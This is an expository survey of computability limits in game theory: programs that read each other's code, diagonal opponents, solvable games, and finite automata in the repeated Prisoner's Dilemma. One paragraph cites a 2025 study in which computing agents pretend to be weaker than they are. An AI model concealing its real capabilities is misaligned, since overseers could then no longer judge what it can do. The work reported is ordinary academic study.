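The test holds the opponent's action fixed, although a player might have changed that action by sending a different program. In the game with three rows, a program that always plays a earns 1 against *q*, which plays b. The program fails the test because c would earn 2 against b. But if player 1 sent a program that always plays c, *q* would play a and he would get 0. No program earns more than 1 against *q*, so player 1 could not have made a better choice.

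Rubinstein distinguishes rationality in choosing an action from rationality in choosing a program. No program is always best by the second standard either, and proving this in the Prisoner's Dilemma requires no theory of computation. No program is a best reply to both MIRROR and a program that cooperates only with the exact text of ALWAYS D, because the only best reply to the first is MIRROR itself and the only best reply to the second is ALWAYS D.

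### Other things that programs cannot compute

The diagonal opponents above all run the program they are facing. In a repeated game, a player may have no computable best reply, meaning none that a Turing machine can carry out, even to an opponent that reads no code. *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* (1996) considers games that go on forever, with later payoffs counting for less than earlier ones. In a large class of these games, including the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, some computable strategies have no computable best reply. This is more like Rabin's result, in which a good strategy exists but no program can follow it.

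Finding an equilibrium is a separate problem from finding a reply, and it can also be impossible. *The rationality/computability trade-off in finite games* (Prasad, 2009) shows that every finite game with computable payoffs has an equilibrium in which every player uses a computable strategy, but that no algorithm can find an equilibrium for every such game. A program may only be able to approximate a computable payoff ever more closely, so it may be impossible to tell whether two payoffs are exactly equal. This problem does not arise in the small tables used here, because their payoffs are whole numbers.

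### How much the impossibility matters

Rubinstein doubts that the absence of an always-rational machine is a good argument for studying bounded rationality, or how people with limited abilities make decisions. He thinks the interesting difficulties come from simpler limits on time, machine size, and what a player can compute and observe. His own examples support this view, since whether a program passes the test can depend on an arbitrary default action, and the opponent that defeats player 1 in the game with three rows does so by harming player 2.

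Markose takes the opposite view in *Complex Type 4 Structure Changing Dynamics of Digital Agents*. She credits Binmore with seeing that an opponent who can negate whatever he predicts makes game theory incomplete in Gödel's sense. She complains that game theorists have nevertheless kept their theory closed, with a fixed list of actions and no room for surprise. In her model, the actions are programs that always halt. No program can list all of these, because the diagonal method turns any such list into a program that is not on it. If the Liar can predict a player's known actions, the player escapes by constructing a new one. The Liar does the same, which leads to an arms race.

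Markose compares this with viruses and their hosts, and with regulators and the firms they regulate. The comparison depends on the players having an endless supply of possible actions. In Matching Pennies the players can only choose heads or tails, so Binmore's argument does not by itself lead to innovation. The biological evidence she cites shows hosts and parasites changing in response to each other. Her suggestion that organisms do this by constructing something equivalent to Gödel's formula is, as she says, a conjecture.

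*A Decision Theory Can Be Rational or Computable, but Not Both*, an online essay, argues that there is a fundamental limit even without an opponent. Suppose a rational agent always chooses the option that is in fact best for it, and is paid more for correctly answering whether a given program halts. The agent would then answer every such question correctly, which no program can do. The argument is valid, but we don't usually call a person irrational for failing to answer a question that no method can settle.

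Binmore's perfectly rational machine has to meet a similar standard. His argument is a good reason to give up the idea of a player who replies correctly to everyone, however much computing power it has. The argument is much less useful for modelling players with ordinary limits. Herbert Simon, the economist who pioneered the study of bounded rationality, had reached a similar conclusion about perfect rationality from von Neumann and Morgenstern's book. In a 1996 letter that Rubinstein printed, Simon wrote that the possibility of outguessing had made rationality "irremediably ill-defined". He thought the remedy was to observe how people decide, and objected that Rubinstein's models lacked such evidence.

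Limits on computing power can also have effects that the impossibility theorems do not describe. *Will AI Trade?* (2025) studies agents who differ in how much they can compute. In some games, agents with equal power may keep adjusting their strategies without ever reaching a stable outcome. If agents can also pretend to be weaker than they are, Matching Pennies has no Nash equilibrium, because players can no longer use an opponent's apparent power to predict what he will do.

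## Does it help to face only rational opponents?

In the game with three rows, player 2's program *q* defeats every program that player 1 could send, but usually by playing a dominated action. DIAGONAL also does badly for itself, getting 0 in the Battle of the Sexes whenever it avoids matching its opponent. A player who expected his opponents to look after their own payoffs could ignore such programs. The Liar is harder to dismiss, because each time it contradicts its opponent in Matching Pennies it earns 1, the most possible in a single play.

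### Machines that optimise

In a second theorem in *Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games*, Anderlini shows that the impossibility remains when he considers only opponents with sensible aims, which he calls "economically optimizing" machines.

A small game shows how this can happen. It is a reconstruction, not Anderlini's own example. In this game, a machine counts as optimising if its action is a best reply in the match.

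| | Player 2 plays a | Player 2 plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays a** | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| **Player 1 plays b** | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

Player 1 wants to match player 2's action. Player 2 gets 1 whatever happens, so both of his actions are always best replies, and any program he sends is optimising. He can therefore send DIAGONAL, which runs player 1's program and then plays the other action. Player 1's program either halts with the wrong action or never chooses one. Excluding machines that harm themselves does not help player 1 here, because no machine that player 2 could send harms itself.

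This example depends on player 2's indifference. If his payoff from a were 1.01 instead of 1, an optimising player 2 would always play a, and player 1 could safely do the same. The Liar's success in Matching Pennies does not depend on indifference, but in that game no two actions are best replies to each other, so two players cannot both optimise in the same match, whether they are programs or people.

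In the Battle of the Sexes, by contrast, facing only optimising machines solves the whole problem. If the opponent's action is a best reply, it matches player 1's action, so player 1's action is a best reply too. Whether the restriction helps depends on the game, and a machine that has to play every game will meet some in which it does not.

### Deciding whether a player is rational

Anderlini also develops a model of knowledge to interpret his theorems. In his interpretation, they arise because it is impossible always to decide whether a player is rational "in some appropriate sense". In the game with three rows, a is dominant for player 2, so he acts rationally exactly when he plays a. Player 1's best reply is a if player 2 plays a, and c if player 2 plays b. Suppose player 1 had a program that always halted with a best reply. It would print a against every opponent that acted rationally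 towards it and c against every other opponent, so anyone could use it to test opponents for rationality.

No program can always tell whether another program is rational, even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the only rational action is D. A rational program there plays D against every opponent, and Rice's theorem implies that this property is undecidable because it depends only on the program's behaviour. In other words, the set of rational players is not recursive.

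In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program can still play a best reply, because D is a best reply whether or not its opponent is rational. This is no longer true in the game with three rows, where player 1's best reply depends on whether player 2 has acted rationally.

The usual models of knowledge in economics rule out this kind of ignorance because they assume that a player knows everything that follows from what he knows. A player who knew his opponent's program would therefore also know what it was going to do. A player modelled as a Turing machine knows only what it can compute, so it may never find out what its opponent will do, even though it has the opponent's full program from the start. Computer scientists were already studying agents with limited reasoning, and Anderlini cites work on the subject by Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern.

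### Canning's solvable games

Canning assumes that the two players' algorithms are common knowledge, which means each player knows both algorithms, knows that the other knows them, and so on. He shows that an algorithm can act rationally if the games come from a natural class of solvable games and the opponents also use rational algorithms. The outcome is then a Nash equilibrium.

The following reconstruction shows how such an algorithm could work, although Canning's own definitions may differ. Call a game solvable if repeatedly deleting dominated actions leaves exactly one action for each player. A program called SOLVER receives the payoff table, is told which player it is, and does the following:

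1. Delete every action that is worse than some other action of the same player, whatever the opponent does.
2. Repeat step 1 on the smaller table until there is nothing left to delete.
3. Play the one remaining action.

In the game with three rows, SOLVER first deletes b for player 1, because a gives him a higher payoff in both columns. It also deletes b for player 2. With player 2's b gone, a gives player 1 a payoff of 3 and c gives him 0, so SOLVER deletes c. Two SOLVERs therefore play (a, a) and get 3 each. The procedure always stops, because the table is finite and each round except the last removes at least one action.

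SOLVER plays a best reply to every opponent that plays a best reply to it. Let *x* be the action that remains for SOLVER and *y* the one that remains for its opponent. SOLVER never deletes a best reply to *x*, because it deletes an action only if another one does better against every opposing action still in the table, and *x* is always in the table. Since only *y* remains, *y* must be the only best reply to *x*, so an opponent that plays a best reply to SOLVER must play *y*. By the same reasoning, *x* is the only best reply to *y*.

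SOLVER acts as if its opponent is rational. It does not simulate the opponent, so there is no regress, and it does not check whether the opponent is rational, which no program can always determine. When the opponent is not rational, as with *q*, SOLVER's action may not be a best reply.

This standard of rationality applies to actions, so it leads to defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. SOLVER deletes C for both players and plays D. MIRROR is not rational by this standard, because it plays C against its own copy, and C is never a best reply. A player who considers only rational opponents therefore excludes the programs that make cooperation possible.

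### Different domains need different algorithms

SOLVER cannot choose an action in the Battle of the Sexes, because the game has no dominated actions to delete. One could extend it with a rule for choosing between the two equilibria. Suppose one version, FIRST, always plays its part in (a, a), the equilibrium that player 1 prefers, and another version, SECOND, always plays its part in (b, b). Each version replies correctly to copies of itself, but when FIRST meets SECOND, they play different actions and both get 0.

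Canning defines a domain as a collection of games and opposing algorithms, and proves that rational play is possible on many domains but that each requires its own solution algorithm.

FIRST and SECOND alone do not prove this, because a third program could simulate its opponent and match whichever of the two it met. But if a domain can be any collection of opponents to which some algorithm always replies correctly, a diagonal program rules out a universal algorithm. For any program *p*, let AVOIDER contain the text of *p*. When AVOIDER meets *p* in the Battle of the Sexes, it obtains its own text, runs *p* on that text and plays the action *p* does not choose. Against every other opponent, it plays *a*.

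Two AVOIDERs both play *a*, so each replies correctly to the other. A population of AVOIDERs is therefore a domain on which rational play is possible, and the AVOIDER algorithm achieves it. But *p* fails on this domain, because it either never chooses an action or chooses a different one from AVOIDER. Since there is an AVOIDER for every program, no program can play rationally on every such domain.

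AVOIDER is rational towards its own copies but not towards *p*, since it gives up a positive payoff just to avoid a match. So it makes little sense to ask whether a program is rational without saying which opponents it faces.

### How the two results fit together

Anderlini's and Canning's theorems seem to conflict, because Anderlini finds that rational play is impossible even among optimising machines and Canning finds that it is possible among rational ones. But they ask for different things:

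| | Anderlini | Canning |
|---|---|---|
| **Games** | games in table form generally | solvable games, or some other limited domain |
| **Opponents** | all machines, or all optimising machines | opponents in the domain, such as those that use rational algorithms |
| **What a program has to do** | always play the right strategy | play rationally on its own domain |

Canning finds an algorithm for each of many domains. Anderlini proves that no single machine can always succeed, and Canning's own limit has the same form. Canning had already referred to the limits in the title of a 1990 paper, *Rationality, Computability and the Limits of Game Theory*.

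Anderlini and Canning also differ on how a player knows that his opponent is rational. In Anderlini's interpretation, a machine would have to establish this for itself, and in some cases it cannot. Canning assumes it in his theorem, so his result shows how to play against a rational opponent but not how to recognise one.

### Who chooses the domain?

If two programs are rational towards each other, their actions form a Nash equilibrium by definition. The more important part of Canning's result is that a program can compute its own equilibrium action and then stop, even though its opponent is reasoning about it at the same time.

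In a solvable game, a player who sends SOLVER assumes only that his opponent will reply correctly. The two players do not need to agree on anything beforehand, because the table has only one equilibrium. But in the Battle of the Sexes, a player has to decide whether to send FIRST or SECOND, and the payoffs from that choice are:

| | FIRST | SECOND |
|---|---|---|
| **FIRST** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **SECOND** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

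This is the Battle of the Sexes again, with programs in place of actions. Two players who already share a domain will coordinate, but they have no basis within the game for choosing which domain to share. A convention or an agreement could determine the choice, but it would have to come from outside the model. For games like this one, choosing the domain does assume the coordination that the theory was supposed to explain.

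A similar regress arises for players who learn about each other during an infinitely long game. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* (2025) considers Bayesian players, who hold beliefs about their opponents' strategies, update those beliefs as the game goes on, and maximise their expected payoffs. The opponents' strategies depend in turn on their reasoning about the player. Each player's beliefs should give some probability to the strategies his opponents actually use, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. A suitable class of strategies therefore has to include the best replies to beliefs about that same class.

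Such a class resembles one of Canning's domains, in which the opponents are themselves rational. A class that is also large enough to be interesting is hard to find. According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth*, the first rich class of solutions with a rigorous basis in decision theory appeared only recently.

### When the payoffs are hard to compare

SOLVER has to determine which of two payoffs is larger. This may be impossible when a program can only approximate the payoffs. Prasad's result that no algorithm finds an equilibrium for every game concerns payoffs of this kind.

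The difficulty arises even in a game where only player 1's choice matters. He gets 0 if he chooses *a* and *x* if he chooses *b*, where *x* depends on some program *r*. If *r* halts after *n* steps and prints 1, *x* is 1/2ⁿ. If it halts after *n* steps with any other output, *x* is −1/2ⁿ. If it never halts, *x* is 0.

Anyone can compute *x* to within 1/2ᵏ by running *r* for *k* steps. If *r* has halted by then, *x* is known exactly, and if it hasn't, *x* is less than 1/2ᵏ away from 0. Player 1 also has a simple optimal strategy, which is always to play b if *x* is at least 0 and always to play a otherwise. The difficulty is finding out whether *x* is at least 0.

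Suppose a program called FINDER always halted and output an optimal action for player 1, whatever *r* was. Now let *r* be a program that obtains its own text and runs FINDER on the game built from that text. If FINDER outputs b, *r* prints 0, which makes *x* negative and b the wrong choice. If FINDER outputs a, *r* prints 1, which makes *x* positive and a the wrong choice. So FINDER cannot exist. With slightly more care, the same argument works if player 1 can also choose at random.

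Here *r* only determines the payoffs, whereas the earlier diagonal programs were opponents. Player 2 has no influence on the result. A player could therefore know that his opponent was perfectly rational and still have no general method for finding an equilibrium.

Prasad also finds that a player's best replies may not be computable even when the equilibria are. The Battle of the Sexes has this property if player 2 can choose at random. Suppose he plays a with probability *t*. Player 1 then expects 2*t* from a and 1 − *t* from b, so a is better if *t* is above 1/3 and b is better if it is below. A program that receives only closer and closer approximations to *t* must choose after seeing finitely many of them. If *t* is exactly 1/3, either choice is correct, but the approximations the program has seen could also have come from a value slightly above or slightly below 1/3. It would make the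 same choice in both of those cases and be wrong in one of them.

These difficulties disappear if the player accepts a small loss. In the game built from *r*, a player who does not mind losing 0.01 can run *r* for seven steps. If *r* has not halted by then, *x* is within 1/128 of 0, and either action is good enough. Prasad shows more generally that approximate equilibria are computable, and so are the responses of players who make errors. If a player only becomes more likely to choose *a* as its advantage grows, his probability of choosing it changes gradually, and a program can approximate that probability without deciding whether *t* is above or below 1/3.

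## What changes when machines play repeatedly and cannot read each other's code?

In the same years, other economists studied machines that cannot read their opponent's code. Two machines play the same game repeatedly, and each machine's only input is the other's past moves. Economists mainly used these models to study how limited memory, or a penalty for using more memory, affects play.

A machine can still test whether its opponent is a copy of itself, but only from the opponent's moves. Graaskamp's entry in Axelrod's tournament played TIT FOR TAT for 50 moves, defected on move 51, and played TIT FOR TAT for five more. It then checked whether its opponent's record looked like its own, and if so continued with TIT FOR TAT. Any program that made the right 56 moves would have passed this check, whatever it did afterwards. MIRROR avoids this weakness by reading its opponent's text.

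### Finite automata

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states and no tape. Its description has four parts: the states, the state in which it starts, a move for each state, and a rule that gives the next state for each combination of current state and opponent's move. TIT FOR TAT needs two states:

| State | Move | Next state if the opponent plays C | Next state if the opponent plays D |
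|---|---|---|---|
| **1 (start)** | C | 1 | 2 |
| **2** | D | 1 | 2 |

The machine's only memory is its current state. State 2 of TIT FOR TAT records that the opponent has just defected, but not how many times it has defected before. If state 2 always led back to itself, the machine would be GRIM, which defects forever after its opponent's first defection. ALWAYS C and ALWAYS D need only one state each.

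No finite automaton can carry out certain strategies. Rubinstein gives the example of playing C and D, then C and two Ds, then C and three Ds, and so on. The runs of D eventually become too long for an automaton with a fixed number of states to count. Two finite automata that play each other must eventually repeat a cycle of moves. If one has two states and the other has five, there are only ten pairs of states, so some pair recurs by round 11 and the moves repeat from then on.

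The number of states is the usual measure of an automaton's complexity. Bavly and Peretz (2019), in *Limits of correlation*, name bounded recall as the other common way to limit a player's memory. A player with bounded recall can base his move only on a fixed number of recent rounds.

### Why the last round matters

Suppose two players know they will play the Prisoner's Dilemma exactly *N* times. In the last round they have no future cooperation to protect, so both defect. Cooperating in the second-to-last round therefore cannot earn a reward, so they defect there too, and the same argument applies to each earlier round, back to the first. In every Nash equilibrium, both players defect throughout. People in experiments often cooperate for much of such a game and earn more than they would by always defecting. Game theorists call this and similar cases finite-horizon paradoxes.

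TIT FOR TAT shows how much depends on the last round. The table gives the results of five ways to play four rounds against it:

| Moves against TIT FOR TAT | Payoff in each round | Total |
|---|---|---|
| C, C, C, C | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8 |
| C, C, C, D | 2, 2, 2, 3 | 9 |
| C, C, D, D | 2, 2, 3, 1 | 8 |
| D, C, C, C | 3, 0, 2, 2 | 7 |
| D, D, D, D | 3, 1, 1, 1 | 6 |

The only way to earn more than 8 is to defect in the last round and no other. An automaton needs four states to do this. TIT FOR TAT plays C in every round, so the automaton cannot tell from its opponent's moves which round it is in and has to count. With only three states, it would return to an earlier state by round 4. Since it keeps seeing the same move, it would then be repeating states in which it had already played C, so it would play C in round 4 as well.

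Defecting only in round *N* takes *N* states. If the limit on each player's machine is at least two states but fewer than *N*, TIT FOR TAT is a best reply to itself. The lecture slides *Rationality and Complexity* also include this result. Two players who send TIT FOR TAT each get 2 in every round. Two players who send ALWAYS D are also in equilibrium, so the limit makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

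### Neyman's bounds

In *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), the mathematician Abraham Neyman showed that cooperation can survive much looser limits. He kept the assumption that players maximise their payoffs and limited only the complexity of their strategies.

Neyman restates the bounds in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*. For any positive whole number *k*, if the number of rounds *T* is large enough and the cap on each player's states lies between *T*^(1/*k*) and *T*^*k*, there is an equilibrium in which the average payoff is within 1/*k* of the payoff from mutual cooperation. The players in this equilibrium choose their machines at random.

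For example, let *k* be 3 and *T* a million. The caps can then be anywhere from 100 to 10¹⁸ states, and the players average at least 1.67 per round, if a million rounds is long enough for the theorem to apply. A machine with 10¹⁸ states can easily count to a million, so TIT FOR TAT would not be a best reply to itself. Cooperation now depends on giving the machines something to remember other than the number of rounds played.

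Rubinstein explains the idea with a simpler game. In every round, each player decides whether to continue or stop, and the game ends as soon as either stops. If both continue, each earns 3. If only one stops, he earns 5 and the other earns nothing. If both stop, each earns 1. As in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, reasoning backward from the last round leads both players to stop in the first.

Suppose the machines can also send messages, there are ten rounds, and each machine has 102 states. Each player picks one of 100 messages at random and sends it in round 1. In every later round, each machine must repeat the other's message, and a machine that does not get its own message back stops in the next round. A machine needs one state for its opening, one for stopping, and one for each of the 100 messages it may have to repeat, which leaves no states for counting rounds.

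Two such machines earn 30 each. A player could earn 32 by stopping in round 10, but he would need to count the rounds. To do this for just one of his opponent's messages, he needs eight states instead of one to repeat that message in rounds 2 to 9, so he has to give up seven other messages. He gains 2 with probability 1/100, an expected gain of 0.02. But with probability 7/100 he receives a message he cannot repeat, and the best he can do then is stop in round 2 and end with 8 instead of 30. The expected loss from this is 1.54, so the change is not worthwhile.

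Neyman's players can communicate only through their moves. In the version outlined in *Rationality and Complexity*, each player opens with a string of cooperations and defections that serves as his "business card". After some rounds that even out the payoffs, the players alternate between long periods of cooperation and short tests in which they play back the two cards combined. If a player makes a mistake, the other defects for the rest of the game. The tests take up few of the rounds, so the average payoff stays close to 2.

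Neyman later extended his result beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma in *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*. But capping memory has no effect if the cap grows exponentially with the length of the game, because the machines can then follow any possible plan. In a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, an opponent's earlier moves can form at most 1,023 sequences. A machine with 1,023 states can have one for each sequence, so the cap doesn't restrict it, and both players defect throughout.

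Memory also affects how well a machine can predict an opponent whose code it cannot read. In repeated Matching Pennies, a machine with *n* states can pick a random string of *n* heads and tails and repeat it forever. An opponent with enough memory could work out the string and then win every round. According to Neyman, Elchanan Ben-Porath proved that an opponent with more states has almost no advantage in a long game unless its number of states grows exponentially with *n*. If that number grows somewhat faster than 2ⁿ, the opponent can eventually win nearly every round.

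### Turing machines with few states

A Turing machine can count with very few states, because it can store the count on its tape. Nimrod Megiddo and Avi Wigderson studied the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between such machines in *On Play by Means of Computing Machines* (1986). They limited the number of internal states but allowed unlimited time and tape, so a machine could record the whole history of the game. Their results still suggested that players could come close to full cooperation in equilibrium.

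To defect in the last round, a machine must be able to identify that round. If the length of the game is not given as an input, the machine's instructions must contain that number, and a small table of instructions can specify only a few numbers. In a simple version of Turing's model with two symbols and two states, plus a halting state, the table has four entries with 12 possibilities each, which allows 12⁴ = 20,736 machines. If each machine can produce one number, together they cover at most about 2 per cent of the numbers from one to a million. Small machines may be able to produce regular numbers such as powers of two, but they cannot produce most numbers.

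### Rubinstein's doubts

Another approach is to subtract a fixed amount from a player's payoff for each state in its machine, instead of capping the number of states. In Rubinstein's stopping game without messages, counting to the last round takes *T* − 1 extra states and raises the payoff by 2. Two machines that never stop are therefore in equilibrium if the deduction per state is at least 2/(*T* − 1), which is only 0.02 in a game of 101 rounds.

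The economist Roy Radner had instead proposed that players ignore gains below some threshold. Rubinstein objects that a threshold of 2, which is enough to support cooperation in a long stopping game, would also justify continuing in a one-round game, where stopping is dominant.

Rubinstein doubts that any of these models resolves the finite-horizon paradoxes. He expects that people would keep cooperating even in a fairly short game, with all the time and talent they needed to analyse it, so their cooperation could not be explained by trouble counting the rounds or by being busy with messages. He thinks the real problem is that the argument for stopping at once is a proof by induction, which is routine in mathematics but not part of ordinary reasoning. On this view, Neyman's theorem shows that limited memory could make cooperation rational, but gives little reason to think that this is why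 people cooperate.

Restricting the available strategies can also affect simulation results. In *Evolution in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Nachbar attributes the success of cooperation in Axelrod's best-known simulation to such restrictions. The simulated game had many equilibria in which players always cooperated and none in which they always defected. In Nachbar's own simulations of the finitely repeated game, defectors eventually eliminated cooperation, though sometimes only after it had flourished for a long time.

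### When unused states are a waste

An infinitely repeated game has no last round to count to, but it has too many equilibria. In the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, players can sustain in equilibrium any pair of average payoffs that a mixture of the four outcomes could produce, as long as each player gets more than the 1 he can guarantee himself. This result, called the folk theorem, holds almost unchanged when players are restricted to finite automata.

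In *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Rubinstein (1986) assumed that players care first about their average payoff and, between machines with equal payoffs, prefer the one with fewer states. He found that even this slight preference for simpler machines greatly reduces the number of equilibria.

Two TIT FOR TATs are no longer in equilibrium. They always cooperate, so neither ever enters state 2, and either player could drop that state and use ALWAYS C for the same payoff. But the best reply to ALWAYS C is ALWAYS D. The threat of punishment keeps both players cooperating, yet neither wants to maintain a state he never uses. Rubinstein compares this with institutions and human abilities that decline when nobody uses them.

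The players' preference for machines with fewer states also affects the pattern of play. If a player makes the same move in two rounds but his opponent does not, he can use a single state for both and tell the rounds apart by his opponent's move. Rubinstein illustrates this with two paratroopers, one of whom has to jump after counting to 100 and the other after counting to 101. The second can avoid counting by jumping just after the first. In equilibrium neither player can save a state like this, so both must change their moves at the same time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players therefore either always make the same move as each other or always make opposite moves.

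In the 1986 paper, Rubinstein also required that neither player want to change his machine at any later stage of the game. This rules out mutual cooperation, because every cycle that includes it has a point where a player can gain by defecting. For example, suppose both machines repeat the sequence D, C, C, C, so that the state needed for punishment stays in use. Each player averages (1 + 2 + 2 + 2)/4 = 1.75. If one player defects in the last C round, he earns 3, and the harshest response his opponent's machine can make is to go to its D state, which it was about to do anyway. By defecting there in every cycle, he averages (1 + 2 + 2 + 3)/4 = 2.

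The remaining possibilities are constant defection and patterns in which the players take turns exploiting each other. If one plays D while the other plays C, and they swap roles every round, each averages 1.5, compared with the 2 each would get if they could both keep cooperating.

In later work with Abreu, Rubinstein required only that the machines be best replies at the start of the game. Mutual cooperation is then possible if the players first show they can punish. With the payoffs used here, a machine can defect for two rounds, cooperate from then on, and return to the start if its opponent defects. A player who drops one of the punishing states can no longer play the opening correctly. A player who defects after the opening gets 3, 1 and 1 over three rounds, instead of 2 in each.

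These results depend on which kinds of complexity are penalized. If players are also penalized for each transition between states, as Jeffrey Banks and Rangarajan Sundaram assumed, only constant defection remains in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Hernández and Solan (2014), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, found that the folk theorem holds again if memory is penalized but players can use mixed automata, which involve random choices. In the simulations that Teck-Hua Ho reported in *Finite automata play repeated prisoners dilemma with information* (1996), cooperation broke down when players were penalized for larger machines, but not when they were penalized each time a machine changed state. Rubinstein considers this sensitivity a merit, because different situations make different things difficult for a player. It also means that assuming a penalty for complexity is not enough to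 support a general conclusion about cooperation.

### A strategy with no computable best reply

Every finite automaton has a best reply that is also a finite automaton, but there may be no finite automaton that can find it. A Turing machine can always find it. John Nachbar and William Zame therefore asked whether Turing machines could also always find best replies to other Turing machines. *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* shows that they sometimes cannot.

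The following small example is not taken from their paper, but it shows how a computable strategy can lack a computable best reply. The players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma for ever, and each payoff counts for half as much as it would have one round earlier. Number all the programs that take no input 1, 2, 3 and so on. An opponent called EXAMINER divides the game into pairs of rounds and does the following:

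1. In the first round of pair *n*, EXAMINER plays C and treats the player's move as a prediction of what program *n* prints.
2. In the second round, EXAMINER repeats the player's move from the first.
3. Before each new pair, EXAMINER runs all the programs from earlier pairs for a number of steps that increases each time. If one of them prints C where the player predicted D, or D where he predicted C, EXAMINER plays D for ever.

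In the second round of each pair the player should play D, since EXAMINER ignores that move. If he predicted C, he gets 2 and then 3, so the pair is worth 2 + 3/2 = 3.5. If he predicted D, he gets 3 and then 1, so the pair is worth 3 + 1/2 = 3.5. Since the totals are equal, only whether EXAMINER ever proves a prediction wrong matters. Once it does, each later pair is worth at most 1 + 1/2 = 1.5.

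A player can avoid this by correctly predicting the output of every program that prints C or D, and predicting anything for the rest. This strategy is a best reply, but no program can carry it out. For any program *p* that plays against EXAMINER, there is a diagonal program that finds its own number *n*, simulates the match up to *p*'s prediction in pair *n*, and prints the other action. EXAMINER eventually detects the mistake and punishes *p*, so *p* is not a best reply.

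EXAMINER is one fixed strategy that never reads *p*'s code, unlike the diagonal opponents in the code-reading game, and no program is a best reply to it. But the loss can be very small. A program can store correct predictions for the first ten pairs, and any punishment after that reduces its payoff by less than 0.000003 in total, because later payoffs count for little.

Jakub Dargaj and Jakob Grue Simonsen (2023) have since characterised all the two-player games that have such strategies when players care about their long-run average payoff instead of discounting later rounds.

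### Signalling an intention to cooperate

Computability can also help players reach a good outcome. In a common-interest game, one pair of payoffs is better for both players than any other. In Anderlini's example, each player gets 3 if both choose one action, 2 if both choose the other, and nothing if their choices differ. If each expects the other to choose the action that gives 2, they are in equilibrium, because a player who switches alone gets nothing.

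*Cooperation and Effective Computability* (Anderlini and Sabourian, 1995) studies common-interest games repeated endlessly by players who use computable strategies and occasionally make errors. It shows that if the errors follow a computable rule and cover a wide enough range of strategies, only the efficient outcome survives, because players can use their early moves to signal that they intend to cooperate. The result does not cover the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is not a common-interest game because a lone defector gets more than he would from mutual cooperation.

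Anderlini's related paper on communication has a similar result for players who exchange messages before playing once. A simplified version of that setting, which is not his proof, shows how errors make a signal credible. Suppose both players expect a payoff of 2, and player 1 normally begins by sending the number 0. With a small probability, an error replaces player 1's program with one drawn at random from a list. The list includes a program called SIGNALLER, which is drawn with probability *w* when an error occurs. The other programs on the list always halt, and none of them runs SIGNALLER.

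SIGNALLER runs the other programs one by one until those it has not run have a total probability of less than *w*. It then sends a nonzero number that none of the programs it has run would send, and chooses the better action. If player 2 receives this number after an error, it is more likely to have come from SIGNALLER than from all the other programs together. He should therefore choose the better action too, because a more than even chance of 3 is worth more than a less than even chance of 2. But then player 1 can send the same number on purpose and get 3, so the players' original expectation of 2 each is no longer an equilibrium.

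This argument needs both conditions on errors. SIGNALLER has to compute which messages are rare, so the errors must follow a rule it can compute. They must also cover enough programs to include SIGNALLER. In a repeated game, the players can encode the number in their opening moves. This does not lower their payoffs if those are measured as long-run averages.

### Charging for computation

Neyman limited what a machine can do, while Rubinstein counted its states against the player. *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) extends Rubinstein's approach to Turing machines. The cost in this model can depend on the machine's running time, memory, length or use of random numbers, and it can vary with the input. In one example, a person is shown a large number and asked whether it is prime. He gets $2 for a correct answer, loses $1,000 for a wrong one, and gets $1 if he declines to answer.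 Under the usual theory, he should work out the answer, however large the number is. In Halpern and Pass's model, he should decline if finding the answer costs more than the extra dollar.

A game with such costs may have no Nash equilibrium, even if it has only a few actions. In rock-paper-scissors, the usual equilibrium is for both players to choose each action with probability 1/3. Suppose that a machine that chooses at random costs 2 and any other machine costs 1. Whatever the opponent does, there is a single action that does at least as well as randomising before costs are counted. Always playing that action costs less, so neither player will randomise in equilibrium. But if neither randomises, at least one of them can gain by switching to the action that beats the other's.

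The same problem arises even if players are penalised only for long computations and not for using randomness. A machine that tosses a fair coin at most *T* times can produce only probabilities of the form *m*/2ᵀ, and 1/3 is not one of them. It can come very close, so there are still approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by switching machines. Halpern and Pass also prove that an exact equilibrium exists under certain conditions, which include having no penalty for randomising.

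Their model also offers a simpler explanation of cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They object that Neyman's equilibria don't explain well what people do, because they require large automata and complicated strategies. Each machine in their model receives its opponent's last move as input, so TIT FOR TAT needs no memory, but a machine that defects only in the last round has to count rounds. In their example, defecting in the last round adds 2 to a machine's payoff. If each payoff is worth 0.9 times what it would have been a round earlier and the game lasts 50 rounds, that gain is worth only about 0.01. If using memory lowers a machine's payoff by more than that, TIT FOR TAT is a best reply to itself.

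In Rubinstein's infinite game, by contrast, TIT FOR TAT incurs a penalty for a second state that it never uses, and this penalty on memory stops mutual TIT FOR TAT from being an equilibrium. The two models give opposite results partly because they count memory differently. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that almost any strategy can be made an equilibrium by assuming a large enough penalty for switching to another. They reply that people do keep using strategies they know are not the best because changing is too much trouble.

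None of these models accounts for the effort of choosing a machine. Rubinstein notes that this choice is in some ways harder than finding the best strategy in an ordinary repeated game, because the player must also weigh the machine's complexity. He defends the omission by pointing out that people often make elaborate calculations about how to instruct agents of limited ability. Halpern and Pass consider it appropriate for players who already know how the machines behave, from either experiment or theoretical analysis.

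## Is equilibrium among machines reached by reasoning or by adaptation?

In *Modeling Rational Players*, Binmore distinguished between eductive accounts, in which players reach equilibrium by reasoning about one another, and evolutive accounts, in which they reach it by trial, error and selection over many plays. These correspond roughly to Halpern and Pass's theoretical analysis and experience, respectively. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes evolutive agents as having "no clear idea what is going on", though economic, social or biological pressure pushes them towards equilibrium.

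### One coordination game, two routes

The encyclopedia's opening example, the stag hunt, can be solved either way. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Hare** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

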